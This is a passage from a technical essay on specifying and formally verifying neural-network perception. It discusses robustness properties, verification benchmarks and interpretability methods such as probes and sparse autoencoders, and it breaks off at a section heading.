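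there is a scene s with a visible pedestrian such that R(s) = x

As a recogniser this would be hopeless, because a program would have to search through all possible scenes for one that matched the camera image. But a proof does not require that search. Take the property "for every image x, if some scene with a visible pedestrian produces x, then the network brakes". It is logically equivalent to

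for every scene s with a visible pedestrian, the network brakes on R(s)

In this version the property starts from scenes that contain pedestrians by construction, and R produces the images, so nothing has to recognise a pedestrian in them. People can write R by hand from geometry and optics. Film studios and game developers were drawing convincing street scenes when nobody could write a good pedestrian detector. So someone may be able to write the property even if nobody can write the recogniser.

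It is less clear whether this amounts to a short statement of what it is to see a pedestrian. The line itself is short, but R is a large program, and "scene with a visible pedestrian" needs a definition of its own:

- The word "visible" is essential. Without it, a picture of a parked van would count, because someone might be standing behind the van. A rendering program can handle this by counting the pixels that come from the person's body and requiring, say, at least 500.
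- Real photographs contain noise, so R(s) = x would almost never hold exactly unless the scene description included the noise too.
- Two scenes can produce the same image. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus may look just like a person, and the condition counts it as one. What people mean by "shows a pedestrian" is probably closer to "the likeliest scene behind this image contains a pedestrian", which would require a probability for every scene.
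- Someone still has to say which three-dimensional shapes are people. This takes a library of bodies, clothes, postures and wheelchairs, and there is no test for whether the library is complete.

The last problem is like the one with the bar templates, but smaller. The library needs no separate entries for distance, viewpoint or lighting, because R computes their effects. Rendering deals with much of what Smeulders and colleagues called the sensory gap, but leaves open what counts as a person.

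ACAS Xu's designers already had a complete specification, in the form of a table, and trained the networks to imitate it. People therefore use learning for reasons other than the lack of a specification, such as to make a program smaller or faster.

### Expressible, writable and warranted

The remaining premise is that nobody can write a recogniser of stop signs. Yet a trained recogniser is already a formula over pixels. With two hidden layers, for example, it might be

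W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ > 0

where x is the list of pixel values and the image counts as showing a stop sign if the inequality holds. This formula uses the same operations as the network that the verifier has to check, so a verifier that accepts one can accept the other.

Even without training, a formula for which images show a stop sign must exist, because the number of possible images is finite. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Once somebody has ruled on the disputed cases, a list of all the images that show a stop sign would be an exact condition, though nobody could ever write it down.

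A condition is expressible if some formula picks out the right images, writable if somebody can produce that formula, and warranted if there is good reason to believe that the formula picks out the right images. In this debate, "impossible" can mean that a condition is not expressible, not writable, or not warranted.

Formulas that recognise stop signs and pedestrians can be expressed. Whether anyone can write them depends on whether training counts as writing. Nobody has written a good recogniser by hand, and even Dalal and Triggs, who designed every feature themselves, used a trained classifier for the final decision. But a small team with enough labelled photographs can train one. If training counts, the premise is false. If only writing by hand counts, the premise is true but the conclusion does not follow, because a property needs a formula, and a trained one is logically as good as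 a handwritten one.

Whether people can read a condition affects how well they can justify it. Someone who reads "the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet" knows which situations the condition covers and can object if they are the wrong ones. Nobody can do this by reading a million weights. Salay and Czarnecki require a specification to cover a large set of cases, have an exact meaning, allow a program to reason about it, and allow a person who examines it to grasp the limits of the set. A trained recogniser meets all of these requirements except the last.

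Salay and Czarnecki are willing to count a "deformable part model" as a specification, even though training on examples sets its details. The model is a kind of jointed figure whose parts can shift relative to one another, and they accept it because people can inspect it and see roughly what would fit it. So on their criteria, a learned condition is a problem when people cannot read it, not simply because it is learned.

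Tests can give some reason to trust a condition that nobody can read. If a recogniser labels 99.9 percent of a large set of new photographs correctly, that is good evidence that it will do well on similar photographs. It is weaker support for a proof, for two reasons.

A wrong formula may score as well on the test set as a right one. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* describes training on images as a search for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on a given set of labelled images. This is a proxy for a model that classifies any image correctly, and many different formulas can do equally well on it. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) reports that models may behave inconsistently in deployment even after engineers have dealt with well-known problems such as poor data, and that behaviour can vary from one training run to the next.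 If two runs produce recognisers that have the same test score but disagree about stop signs in fog, at least one of them is the wrong precondition, and the score can't be used to identify which.

Also, a verifier's search includes arrangements of pixels unlike anything in the test set, and it does not draw photographs at random. A recogniser's rare mistakes matter little when it labels holiday pictures, but the search may find exactly those mistakes.

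According to *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), a written specification of the test data could serve as the requirement for a learned model, replacing the usual practice of splitting the available data into training and test sets. Such a specification is useful because people can read a demand for night scenes, rain and wheelchair users, and check whether the data meets it. Salay and Czarnecki want such demands too, but deny that a training set can replace a specification. They argue that a training set is always incomplete, may not be representative, and often contains too few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. Their objection seems right for proofs, because even a well-chosen set of examples doesn't determine the correct output for an image outside it.

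The main obstacle to using a trained recogniser as a precondition is therefore the lack of justification for trusting it. A precondition based on rendered scenes is a little easier to justify, because people can inspect the scenes and the optics and judge much of the condition for themselves. They still need evidence that the rendered images resemble what a real camera records.

### Knowing more than one can tell

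People recognise pedestrians without effort but cannot write down how they do it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, considered this normal. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was that people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi discussed an apparent exception, in which a witness put together a likeness of a face by choosing from a large police collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But the witness still had to recognise the right nose, and could not say how. Salay and Czarnecki's formula for a pedestrian has the same weakness, because it replaces the pedestrian with several other things that people can recognise but not define.

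This explains why asking people for the rule does not work, but it is only weak evidence that no rule can be stated. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave a rule for riding a bicycle. At a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve that the cyclist has to steer is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this, and knowing it would not help much with learning to ride. The rule came from analysing the physics of the bicycle, and interviews with cyclists would not have produced it. Nobody has found a comparably short rule for pedestrians, and there may not be one. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence from psychology that rules capture human categories only partly and that examples are needed as well.

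Tacit knowledge can also supply some of the missing warrant. People who cannot define a pedestrian can still tell whether an image shows one, so a single image can refute a proposed condition, for instance by showing a wheelchair user whom the condition leaves out. Salay and Czarnecki observe that someone who inspected a pedestrian classifier with readable workings could spot "bad logic" in it without any specification, because everybody is an expert on pedestrians. However, no number of such judgements can confirm a condition for all images. Similarly, researchers can find the value of Huang and colleagues' function f for any one image by asking someone, but they cannot put f into a formula that a verifier could use. It may not even be a single function, since people sometimes disagree about what an image shows.

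### Whether a learned model can have bugs

If a network has no specification, it is unclear what would make its output wrong. Kaestner compares two pieces of software. One calculates tax deductions, and the comment above its code cites the relevant part of US tax law. The law determines the right answer for every taxpayer, so a single wrong result is a bug. The other takes a medical scan and reports whether the patient has cancer. Its comment has four question marks in place of a legal citation. Engineers have examples, goals and intuitions about cancer, but no rules that settle the right answer for every scan, and they usually accept some wrong predictions.

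He therefore advises students to avoid the term "model bug" and to ask how well a model fits its purpose, instead of whether it is correct. This advice relies on software engineering's distinction between verification, which checks a program against its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification is what people need. Kaestner's example of a validation failure is Ariane 5, a rocket whose software worked as specified but which exploded after launch because the inputs went beyond the range that the specification allowed for. His "pet theory", set out in a 2020 essay, is that machine learning is a form of requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system should do. On this view, training is partly a way to find out what people want, so it makes more sense to validate the resulting model than to verify it.

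This fits a classifier specified only by labelled examples. It fits less well once someone has written a partial specification, because the network can then violate that specification. With ACAS Xu, for example, Katz and colleagues attributed one failed property to a fault in the network and another to a fault in the property itself, so the same system needed both verification and validation. Similarly, if a pedestrian detector changes its answer when a photograph moves by one pixel, someone can state that fault exactly even if nobody can define a pedestrian.

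Kaestner himself warns against overstating the contrast. Most specifications of ordinary software are informal and incomplete, proofs of correctness are expensive and rare, and teams often settle for "good enough". A learned network with a partial specification is similar in this respect to much of the software already in use. The difference is that when the specification leaves out a case, a tester of tax software can still consult the law, while a tester of a pedestrian detector has to ask people what they see.

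## Properties that do not mention what the input shows

A tester who cannot define a pedestrian can still ask someone whether one particular photograph shows one. Local robustness needs only that single answer, and most research on verification has settled on it. The property requires a network to give the same output for every input within a set distance of a given input. If x* is the photograph, ε the permitted distance and f the network, it reads

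if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

The double bars stand for the distance between two images, which verifiers usually measure as the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 lets every pixel become up to 0.05 lighter or darker, independently of the others.

### One labelled example in place of a concept

The precondition is a pair of inequalities for each pixel, like the ones Ryou and colleagues wrote for each sound sample. The postcondition is that the label the network gave to x* still scores higher than every other label. Neither condition mentions pedestrians. Whoever labelled the photograph supplied that concept, and only for that photograph.

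The region within ε of x* also needs only one group of inequalities, because the average of any two images in the region is in the region too. A property about dark bars needed a separate group for every position of the bar, because the average of two images with bars may contain no bar. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, an ε of 0.05 leaves each pixel at least 13 possible values, so the one group covers more than 10⁸⁷⁰ images.

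Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain the field's preference similarly in *The CAISAR Platform*. They write that, for images and text, specifying what the network should do is often impractical "if not impossible", while local robustness remains well defined. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the interest in robustness to the discovery by Christian Szegedy and others of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly to see but enough to change the answers of even the most accurate image networks. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are in no dataset.

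One variant of the formula, for networks that output a number such as a steering angle, limits the change in output to some δ. Another, Lipschitz robustness, limits it to K times the change in the input.

In all these versions, the property compares the network's answers only with each other. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to everything is robust around every photograph, for any ε. Researchers therefore usually check robustness only around examples that the network classifies correctly.

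They also cannot simply require robustness around every possible input, because small steps add up, as with the one-pixel shifts, and every image would have to get the same label. Versions of robustness that apply everywhere therefore need an exception. Cordeiro and colleagues mention confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change only close to the boundary between two labels.

### Brightness, contrast, rotation and blur

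When every pixel changes independently, the result looks like static. Clouds, dusk and a dirty lens instead change many pixels together, and a property can describe such changes with a formula that has one adjustable number.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) did this for a prototype from Airbus. The company had filmed 400 flights over two years, and its engineers cut out pictures of objects that a taxiing aircraft might meet. They shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 grey pixels and trained a network with about 8,000 ReLUs to classify each one as aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative" (no object). The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3 percent). Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

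The team wrote three properties for each correctly classified picture x*, all with the postcondition that the class stays the same:

| Change | Images covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Each pixel changes independently | By at most ε |
| Brightness | x* + b, with the same b for every pixel | b lies between −β and β |
| Contrast | μ + c(x* − μ), which stretches or shrinks each pixel's difference from a fixed mean μ | c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ |

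An extra layer in front of the network lets any verifier that can check noise also check brightness and contrast. For brightness, the layer takes the picture and a number b, and adds b to every pixel. The picture stays fixed while the verifier searches over b. Letting the pixels vary as well combines noise with brightness. Contrast is harder because it multiplies the picture by a number c, and verifiers generally need linear operations. Each picture therefore needed its own network, and contrast could not be combined with noise.

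They tried noise up to 0.2, brightness up to 0.5 and contrast up to 0.9. A proof for a large change also covers smaller ones, and a counterexample for a small change also refutes the property for larger ones, so about 60 percent of the queries were unnecessary. The rest took more than 17,000 runs of the verifier, with a limit of over six hours per query. The analysis of noise and brightness ran out of time for 48 of the pictures.

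The network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can partly reduce camera noise but outdoor light is unpredictable. Only the size of the difference was informative, because noise had to be at least as harmful as the other two. Making every pixel 0.1 brighter is one of the changes that noise of 0.1 allows, so a network that withstands the noise must also withstand the brightening, and the same is true of contrast.

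Rotation and blur are harder to put into a verifier because they mix neighbouring pixels. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) handled them without a solver. Their program, VeriVis, runs the network on every distinct picture the transformation can produce. An angle can take infinitely many values, but pixel positions and brightness levels are whole numbers, so many slightly different angles produce exactly the same picture. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, at most 95,496 angles need checking. Checking them all amounts to a proof for that image, and it works even on a commercial service whose network nobody outside can inspect. The method is impractical for independent changes to every pixel, because the number of possible images then has hundreds of digits.

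Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to check twelve such properties on fifteen vision systems. On average, it verified a property for 31.7 percent of the images, and it found thousands of violations. These figures are too old to describe current networks, but the reasoning behind the properties still applies. They point out that we can require a car's steering angle to stay nearly the same when only the light on the road changes, even though nobody can write down everything a human driver does.

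### When the right answer changes inside the region

Local robustness expresses what people want only if a person would give every image in the region the same label. The formula does not include this premise, and no verifier checks it.

The premise is certainly false for a large enough ε. A uniformly mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so a network that is robust at that distance around both a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 must give both the same answer it gives the grey image. More generally, once ε reaches half the distance between two examples with different labels, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so no network can classify both examples correctly and be robust around both.

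A change that is small by the chosen measure can also alter what the input shows. In a picture of a distant traffic light, a dozen pixels may determine whether the light is red or green. If a property allows any dozen pixels to change freely, it requires the network to give the same output for both.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such failures in networks that other researchers had certified as robust. They made small changes to images, within the range that the proofs covered, and people then labeled the altered images differently. The networks kept their old answers, as the proofs guaranteed. Tramèr and colleagues call these images invariance-based adversarial examples, to distinguish them from ordinary adversarial examples, which make a network change its answer when it should not.

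Training networks to resist ordinary adversarial examples, in which a small change to the image wrongly changes the network's answer, made them more prone to the opposite error of keeping the same answer when the correct one has changed. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which contain features that predict the label well and also survive large changes to the image. A network can score well by relying on such a feature while ignoring changes that matter to people. In these cases, a verifier that requires the answer to stay the same would reject a better network that changes its answer when people do.

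### How little the regions cover

A smaller ε makes the premise safer, but it also shrinks the set of images that a proof covers. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distances between images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. The largest ε used for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. For every digit, even the two most similar images were further apart than that.

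The distances are large because moving a handwritten 1 one pixel to the right turns some pixels from black to white, which raises the distance to nearly the maximum. Geng and colleagues give an example with a test picture of a 1 and the training picture closest to it. The network classified another image, only 0.2 from that training picture, as an 8. The test picture was further away than that, so any region around the training picture large enough to include the test picture would also include a counterexample.

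Regions around the training pictures covered none of the test pictures, while a condition on which units inside the network are active covered 84 percent of the test pictures of the digit 1. Geng and colleagues call the usual practice "data as specification" and describe the result as overfitted, a term for models that fit their training examples but not new ones.

This is a strong objection to treating a collection of robustness proofs as a proof that a network recognises the digit 1. It matters less to an engineer who only wants to know whether slight disturbances can change an answer. In principle, the engineer could also verify a region around each new image as it arrives, which would remove the coverage problem. But a new image has no label, so the proof would show that the answer is stable, not that it is right. Verification can also take hours, which is too long for a taxiing aircraft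 to wait.

### Setting the region by what people can see

Researchers often choose ε largely by convention. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed deriving it from studies of human vision. If people cannot see a change, they must label the image as before, so the hidden premise holds automatically. If they can see the change but still recognise the object, the premise needs a separate argument for each kind of change.

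A requirement in this scheme has three parts: a change written as a formula, a range for its settings, and a statement of how each output should respond. Some outputs should stay the same, while others should follow the change, so that if a car moves ten pixels to the left, the box that the network draws around it should too. To find the range, a program applies stronger and stronger versions of the change and uses a published formula to estimate whether a person would notice.

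One test of this added random noise to a street photograph. The noise was invisible up to a variance of 0.067, according to the formula. Noise with a variance of only 0.001 made the object detector YOLO v4 label a sign as a traffic light and detect a car that it had missed in the original photograph. The second change is an improvement, but it also violates the requirement, because the requirement uses the network's original answer as the standard.

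The range looks doubtful. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means that a typical pixel changes by about a quarter of the scale, which most people would see as heavy grain. The estimate of what people notice may therefore be a poor substitute for asking them. This random noise also has no upper limit, so it could in principle produce any image. A property that must hold for every input therefore needs a firm bound on the noise, or else it has to be restated in terms of probabilities. Hu and colleagues tested their requirement but left its verification for later. They also left open how to handle changes that have no simple formula but that people cope with easily, such as a pedestrian putting on different clothes.

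### A dull property that is hard to prove

Kuper found robustness properties boring because researchers already know how to state them, while more interesting properties are hard even to express. She suspected some of her co-authors would disagree, and she accepted that there was still plenty of work to do on robustness, including finding meaningful ways to measure it and making solvers faster.

Solvers have improved considerably, but robustness is still hard for them to verify. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, tested a new search method on 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The method cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe one competition benchmark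 in which each pixel value may change by only one step out of 255. Its networks are vision transformers, a modern design, but the proposers made them unusually small because larger ones would be too hard to verify. The networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

Robustness results are useful too. Pei and colleagues retrained networks on the violations that VeriVis found, which reduced violations by up to 60.2 percent. Elboher and colleagues expect that aviation authorities may require confirmed robustness before they certify an image classifier. And because the same property applies to almost any network, researchers can use it to compare verifiers without first agreeing on how to define a pedestrian. Kuper's complaint still applies, since a network can pass all of these checks and consistently misclassify people.

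### What the competition checks

The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related properties and networks. Going by the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, they divide as follows:

| What the properties require | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 10 | Photographs, traffic signs, handwritten digits, sentences |
| Robustness and other things | 2 | Predicting how long an aircraft part will last |
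| Something else | 10 | ACAS Xu, power grids, controllers, artificial tests of the verifiers |
| No description given | 3 | |

Robustness therefore accounts for less than half of the benchmarks, but whether a benchmark is about robustness is closely tied to its type of input. Apart from the artificial tests, every described benchmark in which a network labels or locates things in real pictures is about robustness. Most of the practical benchmarks in the third row use inputs such as speeds, positions or electrical loads. Two involve camera images, but a generator produces them from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle, and the property is about those numbers.

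Even changes described in physical terms can end up as limits on pixel values. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves or turns very slightly in a room, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The verifier receives the darkest and lightest values each pixel could take during the movement.

Part of the explanation might be the language people have to write the properties in. Alberti and colleagues report that the designers of VNN-LIB, the competition's format, had local robustness in mind. Its first version handles bounds on inputs and comparisons between outputs well, but it allows only one network per property and cannot refer to units inside that network. Benchmark authors worked around such restrictions by changing the network. The power-grid team built the sines and cosines of the electrical equations into the network because the format had neither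 function. Another team needed to compare outputs with inputs, so they added a connection that copied the inputs into the output.

In December 2025 Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers of VNN-LIB, announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that a specification can now declare several networks, or two copies of one network, and refer to values in hidden layers. The new version also defines exactly what each formula means, which the old one did not. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and that the verifiers could handle most of them.

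CAISAR is even more convenient because it can apply one definition of robustness to a whole file of labelled examples and send the queries to any of nine verification tools. It can also express requirements involving two networks, for example that a compressed network's output never differs from the original's by more than 0.125.

These languages remove real obstacles, but an author who wants to write a property about stop signs still has to get a condition for "stop sign" from somewhere else. In VNN-LIB 2.0, X[0,2] refers to the number in row 0 and column 2 of the input. An author can add, subtract, multiply and compare such numbers, and join the comparisons with "and" and "or". The new version also lets an author declare a second network and use its output as the condition for "stop sign".

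## What depth does to the input

Since nobody can describe a stop sign in pixels, someone writing a property might hope to find the description already inside the network. Kuper gave some reason for this hope when she wrote that deep networks handle low-level inputs mostly by having "lots of layers", with successive layers working on increasingly abstract representations of the input. If she is right, a late layer might contain a number that stands for "stop sign", and a property about that number could be as short as one about the distance to an aircraft.

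### Two senses of "deep"

People may call a network deep because it has many layers, or because it starts from raw input and learns its own features. As Kuper noted, the ACAS Xu networks are deep only in the first sense. A network that takes pixels but has a single hidden layer is deep only in the second. Most modern vision networks are deep in both senses.

The layers of the ACAS Xu networks made them harder for the solver to verify, but Katz and colleagues did not need to work out what any hidden unit represented, because the inputs were already named quantities. When the inputs are pixels, the hidden layers are the obvious place to look for such quantities.

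### Three tests of abstraction

Kuper's claim can only be checked if "abstract" means something measurable. It could mean any of the following:

- The activations change little when the object moves, or when the light or the pose changes.
- A linear classifier can tell from the activations whether a concept is present. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.
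- Each activation depends on a larger part of the image.

Linear classifiers matter most for stating formal properties because each one is a single linear inequality. If a linear classifier can pick out stop signs from a layer's activations, then "shows a stop sign" can be written as one inequality over those activations. An activation can pass one test and fail another. For example, the average brightness of a street image depends on every pixel and hardly changes when a car moves, but it doesn't help recognise the car.

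### An edge, a corner and a sign

A small invented network shows how layers could produce all three kinds of abstraction. Suppose that a sign is a light rectangle (brightness 0.9) on a dark background (0.1). In the first layer, one unit compares each pixel with its neighbour on the left:

V = ReLU(pixel − left neighbour)

V is 0.8 along the left edge of the sign and 0 everywhere else. Another unit, H, compares each pixel with the neighbour above, so it is 0.8 along the top edge. In the second layer, a corner unit combines the two:

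C = ReLU(V + H − 1)

At the sign's top left pixel, V and H are both 0.8, so C is 0.6. Elsewhere on the two edges, only one of V and H is 0.8, so C is 0. Three similar units detect the other corners.

The third layer takes the largest value of each corner unit within a block of 4 by 4 pixels, which ReLUs can compute in the way that Bollig's small network finds the larger of two numbers. A sign unit then adds the results from four separate blocks, one for each corner:

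S = ReLU(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ − 2)

With all four corners present, S is 0.4. If one is missing, S is 0.

Each edge of the rectangle can be in any of four places, so the inequality S > 0 covers 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 rectangles. Describing them in pixels would take a separate template for each rectangle, as it did for the bars. Making the whole image slightly brighter does not change S, because the first layer only uses differences. S depends on 96 pixels, compared with two for V.

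The sign unit also makes mistakes. At dusk, when the sign might be only 0.5 brighter than its background, every corner unit gives 0 and S misses the sign. In a pure black and white image each corner counts for 1, so three corners are enough to make S positive. Four small light squares in the right places also make S positive. "Sign" is a good name for what S responds to in ordinary images, but a verifier would also consider other images.

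### Evidence from convolutional networks

In a real network, training sets the weights, and nobody designs a unit to detect corners. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied an eight-layer network close to the one that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. For each unit they examined, they found the nine places in a set of photographs where its activation was highest, then traced each activation back to the pixels that caused it. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Those in the third layer responded to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. Some units were harder to interpret. The nine image patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common until the tracing showed that the unit was responding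 to the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, resized and rotated five images. Small changes greatly altered the activations in the first layer but had much less effect on those in the seventh. The network's final output was stable under shifting and resizing, but generally not under rotation.

People describe the units by looking at pictures and deciding what the pictures have in common. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major limitation of these methods. The layer where a given kind of filter appears also varies between designs. In the network studied in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), filters resembling edge detectors appeared only in the third layer.

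In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used a measurement instead of judgement. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each of the 16 blocks of layers in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They trained these probes to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories without changing the network. To keep the probes small, they reduced each feature map (the activations of one unit across the whole image) to a single number.

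| Where the probe was attached | Numbers it received | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 94%, falling to 88% |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 87%, falling to 76% |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77%, falling to 51% |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41%, falling to 31% |

Part of this improvement comes from the method, because later probes received more numbers. The probe at the input received only three, one for each colour, so it could hardly succeed. But the count stayed the same from block 8 to block 13, and the error still fell by 26 percentage points.

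Later layers make information about the photograph easier to use, but they cannot contain any that the pixels lack. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the same file printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone decide to run in time.

However, a concept that is easy to read from a layer was not necessarily learned in training. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. ResNet-50's last layer is itself a linear classifier for the same 1,000 categories, so the final blocks were trained to make those categories easy to read. A requirement about partly hidden signs would need a new probe and its own labelled photographs, and the error might be very different.

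### One unit, many concepts

If a single unit stood for "stop sign", an author could refer to it directly. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) searched for such units by comparing each one with 1,197 concepts. The images they used were labelled pixel by pixel for colours, parts and objects, and as a whole for textures. They marked the areas where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent and measured how much these areas overlapped with each concept. In AlexNet, the 2012 winner, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more units matched objects and parts in the fifth.

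A unit counted as a detector if its overlap with a concept was more than 4 percent of the area covered by either one. This standard is generous, since a unit that marks 100 pixels can pass as a lamp detector when only 8 of them fall on the 100 pixels that lamps occupy. Bau and colleagues found that the threshold hardly affected how networks compared with one another, so the measure suits their purpose of comparing networks. But a unit that passes could still be a very poor way to express a precondition about lamps.

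Researchers already had reason to doubt that single units were the right thing to examine. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that random combinations of late units seemed just as meaningful as the units. They suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation, which loses no information, so a matching change in the next layer leaves the network's answers exactly the same. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent.

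Single units therefore line up with concepts more often than random mixtures, at least in that layer. But since the answers were identical, accuracy does not require this alignment. Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, seemed to reduce the alignment considerably. A verifier can handle a mixture as easily as a single unit, because a weighted sum of 256 activations compared with a threshold is still one linear inequality, but the weights are hard to find.

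Many units also respond to several unrelated things. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), an image optimised to strongly activate one late-layer unit was a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) connects this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has independent directions.

Two units can represent three features, for instance, if each feature has its own direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

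a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present (these units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative). To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and applies a ReLU. If only a is present, the reading for a is 1 and those for b and c are 0. If a and b are both present, their readings are both 0.5. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0, the same as when the image contains none of them.

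This arrangement works well if the three features rarely occur together, and it lets a small network represent more features. It is much less suitable for a proof, because a verifier must also consider the rare combinations.

### Sparse autoencoders and vision transformers

Much recent work tries to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It expands a list of activations x into a longer list of features z, then rebuilds the activations from z:

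z = ReLU(W·x + b), x̂ = D·z + d

Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping nearly all the numbers in z at zero. Each number in z is meant to stand for one thing, which researchers try to name by looking at the images that activate that number most.

In vision, researchers have mostly applied this to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and update each list in every layer using the others. An extra list, the class token, collects information about the whole image. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images, and reports that the class token contains more information about ImageNet's category hierarchy with each layer. This is consistent with the ResNet-50 probe results.

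In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed the features of a small transformer as it learned. At each of its 12 layers, an autoencoder expanded the 192 numbers of the class token into 960 features. After the first pass through the training data, 70 of the 825 active features they sorted responded mainly to a single ImageNet category. By the end of training, 461 of 1,406 did, and another 42 responded to a small group of related categories. Of the remaining 903, some showed a clear pattern across many categories, while others had no meaning that was obvious to the researchers.

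Early in training, many features also moved towards the input, by an average of about 2.5 layers where the movement was strongest. Unexpectedly, when the network learned all 1,000 ImageNet categories, features in later layers responded to a wider mix of categories than those in earlier layers. On a simpler dataset, later features responded to a narrower mix. Järve and colleagues suggest that 960 features were too few to give each of the 1,000 categories its own. If so, the result reflects the size of the autoencoder as much as the network.

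Depth is also a weaker guide to how much of the image a unit covers in a transformer. In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small neighbourhood in the layer before, so coverage grows with every layer. In a transformer, a patch can draw on the whole image from the first layer. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, looked at the final layer of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They cropped the same image twice, one patch apart, and checked whether each feature remained active at the same spot in the scene. Most stayed active near the same spot, which suggests that they respond to local detail. Others jumped unpredictably and seemed to carry information about the image as a whole. A feature labelled "dog" might therefore respond to the whole animal or only to its fur, even in the last layer.

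The number of features is another obstacle. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applied transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, to a 12-layer version of CLIP and obtained 589,824 features. About 95 percent are inactive for any given image, which leaves roughly 29,000 active. Naming every feature, at one minute each, would take nearly five years of full-time work.

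A longer list would not necessarily be better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders find a unique, complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one might learn nine combinations, such as "blue square", because it can then describe each object with one active feature instead of two.

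Leask and colleagues tested this on two language models. When they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some supplied information that the smaller one had missed, so the smaller list of features was incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder on the features of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people and Germany, so the larger list was not made of basic units either. They conclude that the right size for an autoencoder depends on the task. Their experiments did not include vision models, but autoencoders for those models are under the same pressure to use few active features at once. An author might find a feature for "stop sign" in one autoencoder and features for "red", "sign" and "lettering" in another, and neither set would be the uniquely correct description of the network.

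### Useful features that people cannot see

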